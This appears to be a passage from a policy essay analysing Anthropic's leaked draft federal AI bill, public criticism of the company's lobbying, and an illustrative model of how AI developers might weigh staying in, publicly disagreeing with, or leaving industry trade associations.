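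Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected that federal rules couldn't change as the technology did. The Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could have tightened the rules.

Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was similarly mixed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), judging the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no bill at all.

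#### How Anthropic defended it

Anthropic's defense changed over about seven weeks. At first, a spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the company's framework and called them sensible policies that Congress should act on.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic hoped Congress would pass. He acknowledged that the preemption language was imprecise and promised to revise it, in particular to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

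Cimino also defended the court process. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so a judge should guard against its abuse. The damage threshold came from California law, and the government would keep its export controls and national security powers. Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters can't be undone, so officials should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterward.

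Amodei went further in December, admitting that the preemption was too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have packaged the text as something resembling a complete bill, according to 凤凰网科技's translation of his post. He took responsibility but wrote that he hadn't read the draft because the company wasn't seriously pushing to pass it. He said he would otherwise have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with members of Congress. He promised that Anthropic would support federal rules that mainly set a floor.

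He also argued that a power that sounds strict can be lax in practice, because an agency with complete discretion to block models may never develop a rigorous process, whereas one that must justify its decisions in court has to. This is a reasonable argument for involving a court, but not for having the court consider only the harm from blocking a model, or for taking away states' power to act.

The claim that Amodei hadn't read the draft makes the draft weaker evidence of what he wants. But a lawmaker who met Anthropic's staff that autumn would have received it, whatever the company's chief executive believed. If a company's lobbyists can circulate something its leader later disowns, lawmakers have less reason to rely on the leader's essays.

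### Why private drafting counts for more

A company that endorses a bill in public can earn praise from employees, journalists and safety advocates. It can expect much less praise for a confidential draft, so it has less reason to ask for anything it doesn't want. A draft also has to settle details that a public statement can leave vague, such as who chooses the evaluators and what a court must consider.

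Private drafts aren't perfect evidence of what a company wants. A sincere company might offer a weak bill because it thinks a stronger one can't pass. Amodei described Anthropic's work on SB 1047 this way, writing that the original bill had no chance unless at least one large developer was neutral. Staff can also make mistakes. But a company normally expects others to bargain down its first proposal. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a company circulating a bill is asking for what the bill contains.

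Suppose 20% of sincere developers would privately circulate a draft like Anthropic's, compared with 60% of insincere ones. An observer who was 50% confident of Anthropic's sincerity before the leak should then be only 25% confident. If Amodei's explanation persuades the observer that 40% of sincere developers would make such a mistake, that confidence should be 40% instead. The explanation restores some of the observer's confidence but can't turn the draft into evidence in Anthropic's favor.

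The revised position is weaker evidence than the draft, because Amodei announced it publicly under pressure from people whose approval Anthropic wants. New text given to lawmakers would be more convincing.

The same reasoning could help Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company had worked on an earlier, stronger version of SB 53, and that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large developer from opposing it. If Anthropic published that version and the author's office confirmed when it had received the text, that would show that the company had privately asked for stricter rules than it endorsed in public.

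### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also wrote that Anthropic had weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concluded that the company "is not a safe AI company".

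The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) emphasizes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* how rarely the signatories agree. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

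That range makes the statement notable but harder to interpret. An accelerationist is likely to think a regulation self-serving because it is too strict, while an AI safety advocate may think the same regulation too weak. Both could sign the sentence about lobbying without agreeing on any bill. Some signatories, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, also work for companies with their own interest in the rules.

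The specific accusations matter more than the number of famous names. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the accusation about self-improving AI, since he found that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic also did change its safety policy in February. Constantin reports the center's claim that Anthropic worked to weaken AI safety bills, and the leaked draft is the best evidence for that claim. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is less clear, because it asked for weaker enforcement but then cautiously favored the amended bill.

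Anthropic isn't known to have replied directly to the statement. Amodei's essay of November 30 answered part of it by announcing that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This was a real sacrifice, and Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, so the delay isn't evidence that Anthropic supports a law. Amodei answered the lobbying charge more directly in the December post, where he insisted that Anthropic had always advocated the positions it published, apart from errors in execution, and credited the company with a key role in passing the Illinois law.

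Soares set a higher standard the day after the statement, arguing in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence under dangerous conditions must do everything possible to change those conditions. That may be the right moral standard, but it is a poor test of sincerity because almost every company would fail it, including one that sincerely wanted strict laws and made ordinary compromises to get them.

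### Tests that separate the motives

A better test is whether a developer supports rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals. Suppose a developer gains $1 of business for every $2 that a law costs its rivals. One law costs the developer $10 million and its rivals $50 million, so the developer ends up $15 million better off. Another costs the developer $50 million and its rivals $10 million, so the developer ends up $45 million worse off. A purely commercial company would support only the first law. A company that valued the safety benefits of each law at $60 million would support both, so only its support for the second would distinguish it from the commercial company.

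Several provisions in current proposals could work like the second law, or could at least remove the private benefits that make support suspicious:

| Provision | Why an insincere leader would resist it | Anthropic's record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting period before a new model can help build its successor | It slows whoever is furthest ahead in automating research | Amodei promised support, but named no bill |
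| An exemption for smaller rivals | It gives up the chance to raise their costs | Praised the exemption in SB 53 |
| Licensing of evaluators by someone other than the developers | It prevents developers from shopping for lenient checks | Its June framework called for exploring a licensing system; the leaked draft let evaluators certify themselves |
| A regulator that can tighten the rules later | It prevents the leader from freezing the rules at its current practice | Absent from the leaked draft |
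| Freedom for states to go further | It removes the reward of relief from state laws | Overridden in the leaked draft; Amodei later favored a federal floor |

The waiting period is probably the most informative of these. If Anthropic's business depends on using AI to improve AI, a mandatory pause in that process would restrict its main commercial plan, and Anthropic could easily lose more than a rival that was further behind. But an insincere company might still praise the idea if it expected Congress to ignore it, so evidence of sincerity would have to come from lobbying for a specific bill that could pass.

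Observers should also look at what a developer does when legislators remove its private benefit from a bill. For instance, a sponsor could keep the audits and waiting periods but drop any limit on state laws, then ask the developer for written amendments. If the amendments it submitted behind closed doors restored the limit or weakened the government's power to block models, they would be stronger evidence of its priorities than another public endorsement.

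## Choosing among the options

A developer can compare its options by estimating what each would gain and cost, relative to staying in its association and saying nothing:

**score = (change in the law's chance × value of the law) + credibility gained − services lost − retaliation risked**

- **Change in chance × value.** An option can improve a bill's odds by softening the association's position or by showing legislators that the industry is divided.
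- **Credibility gained.** This is what it's worth to the company when legislators, recruits and its own staff believe it. Credibility can fade quickly. Six weeks after leaving ITI, Anthropic was on the defensive over its draft federal bill, as Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported.
- **Services lost.** These include legal help, early information and introductions. The term also counts money, so dues saved reduce it and contributions to a coalition increase it.
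- **Retaliation risked.** This is the chance of retaliation times the harm it would do. It could come from business partners, since Anthropic's backers Amazon and Nvidia were both ITI members in March 2026, as Reuters noted. It could also come from officials, which is harder to estimate. According to CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the Pentagon had never publicly used the most obvious legal authority for its supply-chain designation against any company. That dispute wasn't about an association, but it shows that past cases can be a poor guide to the risk.

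The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the law is worth 100 points to each developer, so raising its chance of passing by one percentage point is worth one point. The points are relative to each company's size, so scores can't be compared across companies.

### Three developers

**The small developer** relies on its association for access to officials and would struggle to replace the association's services, but it has little influence in a group with more than 100 members. Liquid AI, which has joined TechNet, is roughly this size, although it isn't known to disagree with TechNet about anything.

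**A large independent developer** such as Anthropic or OpenAI has its own lawyers and lobbyists. It benefits from the association's help but could manage without it.

**The AI unit inside a conglomerate**, such as Google DeepMind, belongs to associations only through its parent, which also has interests in advertising, cloud contracts or phones. The parent may even agree with the association, as Meta and Microsoft did when they backed Senator Cruz's AI framework in their own names. If the parent could improve the bill's odds by 8 percentage points by pressing the association, but the unit had only a one-in-four chance of persuading it to try, the unit's private influence would raise them by an expected 2 points.

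| Input, in points | Small | Large independent | Conglomerate unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better odds from arguing privately | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Better odds from backing the bill publicly | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Better odds from withdrawing name and dues | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Better odds from a coalition | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Credibility from publishing / leaving | 8 / 10 | 6 / 8 | 6 / 8 |
| Services lost by publishing / leaving | 3 / 14 | 1 / 6 | 1 / 30 |
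| Retaliation risked by publishing / leaving | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Cost of a coalition | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A few more assumptions complete the model. Publishing a disagreement halves the developer's private influence, because the association doesn't want to be seen giving in. A coalition adds 2 points of credibility. Observers halve all of the developer's credibility while it still pays dues to the other side. A developer that never joins loses the same services as one that leaves, but gains half the credibility and faces half the retaliation.

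For the large developer, staying and publishing scores 7. This option gains 4 points for improving the bill's odds through public support, 2 for improving them through the developer's remaining private influence, and 3 for credibility after the discount. It loses 1 point for services and 1 for retaliation.

| Option | Small | Large independent | Conglomerate unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and argue privately | **2** | 4 | 2 |
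| Stay, argue privately and join a coalition | 1 | 6 | **5** |
| Stay and publish disagreements | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Stay, publish and join a coalition | 0 | **9** | 4 |
| Leave and say why | −7 | 5 | −23 |
| Leave, say why and join a coalition | −7 | 8 | −19 |
| Never join, but back the bill publicly | −10 | 2 | −25 |
| Never join, back the bill and join a coalition | −10 | 5 | −21 |

A one-point gap between guesses this rough is close to a tie. The small developer should therefore probably argue privately, but it could tell the bill's author in a meeting that the association doesn't speak for it. That would have some of the benefit of publishing, with less risk.

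The large developer does best by staying, publishing and joining a coalition. Leaving scores almost as high. A large developer that would instead lose 100 points from the law, and so wouldn't argue for it privately, would score −9 from the same combination. It would rather say nothing, so the combination is good evidence of sincerity.

The unit can't realistically leave the association, because its parent would lose services that all its businesses use. A coalition lets the unit act under its own name, as long as the members lobby together and avoid the private agreements on output that antitrust law forbids. But if the parent opposes the bill, the unit's main dispute is with its parent, and the association matters much less.

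### Where the ranking changes

#### How far the member can move the association

The large developer's best choice depends heavily on its private influence, which starts at 4 points. Below 2 points, it should leave and join a coalition. Between 2 and 10, it should stay and publish. Above 10, it should stay, join a coalition and keep its argument with the association private, because publicity would reduce its influence too much.

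The mining company BHP is an example of a member with a lot of influence. In 2016 it paid the Minerals Council of Australia A$1.86 million, about 17% of the council's subscription revenue, according to BHP's *Industry association review* (2017). The review, published on December 19, 2017, found that the council's positions on climate and energy differed materially from BHP's, and BHP said it would ask the council to stop lobbying on those points. Twelve weeks later the council released a new policy that BHP (2018) described as aligned with its own. The timing doesn't prove that BHP caused the change, but an association can't easily ignore a member that provides a sixth of its subscription revenue. If ITI's 80 companies paid equal dues, each would provide 1.25% of the total.

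The choice also depends on the other members' views. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models investors who can either sell their shares in a harmful company or try to change it from within. Trying to change the company produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. If most are purely selfish, selling works better, though neither option usually achieves the best outcome. The comparison with associations is loose, because shareholders can outvote managers while an association's members may never get a vote. It still suggests that a developer should consider whether most of the other members would accept the law if someone pressed them. On chip exports, ITI's members probably wouldn't have, given that Nvidia was one of them. Anthropic's private influence on that issue may well have been below 2 points, which would make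 leaving a reasonable choice.

#### How much observers discount a paying member

If observers discount the large developer's credibility by more than about 63%, instead of 50%, leaving with a coalition becomes its best option. A developer can check this by asking a few legislative staff whether its membership affects how they read its letters.

The small developer would do better to publish than to argue privately if observers discount its statement by less than about 38%. Observers who know how much a small company depends on its association should arguably apply a low discount, since the company risks a lot by speaking publicly. The conglomerate unit should publish only if the discount is below a third, which seems unlikely because observers will reasonably ask whether its parent agrees.

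#### One bill or the main agenda

The table assumes a conflict over one bill. Suppose instead that the association opposes the developer on several bills of equal value, as it might if they disagreed about preemption. A member that publishes each disagreement risks losing services and facing retaliation every time. A company that leaves bears those losses once, assuming that other members resent its departure more than its later disagreements with them as an outsider. Credibility and the coalition's cost also count once.

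If there are two bills, staying and leaving each score 17 points for the large developer, assuming it has a coalition either way. With three bills, leaving wins by 26 to 25, and its lead grows by a point with each further bill. The association would probably also make fewer concessions on its main agenda, in which case leaving would win with fewer bills.

The small developer should still stay in the association, but if it faces two or more bills, it should also join a coalition, because it would pay the coalition's fee only once. Leaving would make sense for the unit only if its parent faced more than 25 such bills.

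Higher retaliation affects the choice less than these three assumptions do. Doubling every retaliation figure leaves the best option unchanged for all three developers. The large developer should stop publishing only if it expects to lose more than 4 points to retaliation for publishing, four times the starting figure.

### An order of moves

A developer can take five steps in order, scheduling them backward from the votes on the bill. This lets it find out whether the association will change its position before it decides to leave, and reduces the risk that it will still be arguing when the governor signs or vetoes the bill.

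The annual defense bill has a fairly predictable calendar. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By July 14 the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's version, seven weeks before ITI's letter against it. Here is how the steps could have fitted that calendar for a member that supported the chip bills:

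| Step | When to take it | Date for the 2026 chip bills |
|---|---|---|
| Private objection | Within a week of the bill entering a larger package | July 21 |
| Request for neutrality | Two weeks later, with 14 days to answer | August 4, answer by August 18 |
| Public reservation | Before floor debate, or at once if the association lobbies against the bill | September 11 at the latest |
| Suspension of dues | When leaders begin negotiating the final text | About October 1 |
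| Exit | Before the final text comes out | Mid-November |

The later steps still matter because negotiators can remove a provision at the end. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the previous year's compromise defense bill left out preemption of state AI laws even though President Trump supported preemption. Trump signed that bill on December 18 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). On December 4, 2026, Faisal reported that the final text could come out within days, so a member that waited until then to object would have been too late to influence it.

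Anthropic left ITI within five days of its letter. A developer can reasonably skip steps when the association has already done what the developer wanted to prevent.

State legislatures often leave less time. Legislators amended SB 53 only days before their session ended, so a member that waited for the final text couldn't have completed all five steps. It should have objected at the bill's first hearing. In Massachusetts, a developer that supports outside evaluations but belongs to CCIA or SIIA had 31 days left on December 5. It could object immediately, ask for neutrality by December 12 and write to the six negotiators by December 19. Suspension and exit would probably come too late for this bill, but they could affect the association's position in the next session.

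#### Why suspend before leaving

A company that suspends its membership gives the association an incentive to change its position, since doing so could win the company back. Leaving removes most of that incentive. But suspension is easier to reverse, so observers learn less from it about what the company wants.

BHP followed much of this sequence in October 2020. The Queensland Resources Council, an Australian mining association with 167 member companies, was urging voters to put the Greens last in a state election on October 31. Burton reported in *BHP freezes membership of lobby group over Greens campaign* that BHP objected several times, formally asked the council to withdraw the campaign, and then suspended its membership before the vote. Another miner, South32, also raised concerns. The council's president defended the campaign, so the suspension didn't bring an immediate retreat.

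A developer should read its association's bylaws before it withholds money. If missed dues count as a breach under them, the developer can give up its committee seats and put the money aside until the dispute ends. It should also check the notice period.

### Announcing the exit condition in advance

A useful exit condition names a bill, a possible action by the association and a date, such as "We will give notice by November 15 if the association is still asking Congress to remove this bill." This gives the association a reason to answer a private objection, because it knows what would lead the company to leave. If the company later leaves, critics will also find it harder to argue that it wanted an excuse to drop a membership it barely used.

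The condition can also help separate sincere companies from insincere ones. Suppose announcing it gains a company 4 points of credibility, and there is a 60% chance that the association will refuse to change. A sincere company would lose only 1 point by leaving, so its expected loss is 0.6 points. An insincere company would lose 10 points by leaving or 8 by breaking its word, so it would break its word. Its expected loss is 4.8 points, which is more than the 4 it gains. Only the sincere company should therefore make the announcement.

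If few people noticed a broken promise, and the insincere company lost only 3 points for breaking it, its expected loss would be 1.8 points and it would make the announcement too. In this example, the penalty has to exceed about 6.7 points to deter the company.

Research on international threats gives some idea of whether such penalties exist. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) reports survey experiments in which people punished leaders who threatened another country and then backed down. The penalty grew as the leader escalated. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that these penalties seldom matter in real crises, and that people's concern for their country's reputation hardly depends on whether a leader made an explicit threat. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) ask how people in the threatened country see those penalties in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*.

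The public may not keep track of a developer's promise, so the developer should give the condition in writing to people who will, such as the association's chief executive, the bill's author and its own board.

#### The harm from an unkept threat

Suppose 90% of sincere companies would carry out an announced exit, compared with 30% of insincere ones. An observer who was 50% confident in a company's sincerity should be only about 13% confident after it fails to leave as promised. The company would have done better to promise nothing. It will also have less leverage in its next negotiation with the association.

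So a developer should never announce a condition it wouldn't want to act on. In the scores above, leaving would set the small developer back 7 points, and its association could probably guess that. The developer should promise something smaller, such as a letter to the bill's author. The conglomerate unit can't promise that its parent will leave, but it may be able to promise a statement under its own name.

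BHP's 2017 conditions were more detailed than most, but a developer should change three things before copying them:

- BHP promised to *review* its membership if an association kept lobbying on a point of serious disagreement, which is much easier than promising to leave.
- It allowed associations up to 12 months. The defense bill usually goes from a House committee to the president's desk in about half that time.
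- It asked associations to stop lobbying "unless there is broad industry consensus to the contrary". ITI claimed exactly such a consensus on the chip bills, so it could have kept lobbying under BHP's rule.

BHP also weighed each disagreement against the association's other benefits, much as in the model. It left the World Coal Association, whose benefits it considered narrow. It stayed in the US Chamber of Commerce despite unresolved differences, citing the Chamber's work on free trade and an invitation to join its energy committee. Staying may have been right, but a critic could fairly object that BHP had never said in advance how large a benefit would justify it.

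### Signs an outsider can check

Outsiders usually can't see a private objection when a company makes it. But the company can later publish a dated letter, and the bill's author can confirm hearing about the disagreement before the vote.

If the association agrees to a request for neutrality, its name should no longer appear on new joint letters, testimony or lists of the bill's opponents. Observers should compare documents from before and after the request, and ask legislative staff whether the association is still lobbying in meetings. Public silence alone is weak evidence that the request worked, because the association may not have planned any further statements.

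A public reservation should include a letter in the committee's file, dated before the vote, that names both the bill and the association. The letter should say plainly that the association doesn't speak for the company.

**Suspension of dues.** The company or the association should confirm the date, the reason and what would end the suspension. Outsiders can check whether the company's staff still sit on the association's committees or speak at its events. Member announcements like TechNet's are little help because they don't show who has stopped paying.

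The shareholder advocacy group ACCR pointed out that BHP had spent three years telling shareholders that suspending a membership wasn't workable before it suspended one in Queensland. An AI developer that suspends one membership will find it hard to claim that it can't suspend another.

The best confirmation of a company's exit comes from the association, as when ITI explained to Curi why Anthropic had left. Observers should check whether the company left by its announced date, when its dues stop, and whether it still belongs to another association lobbying against the same bill.
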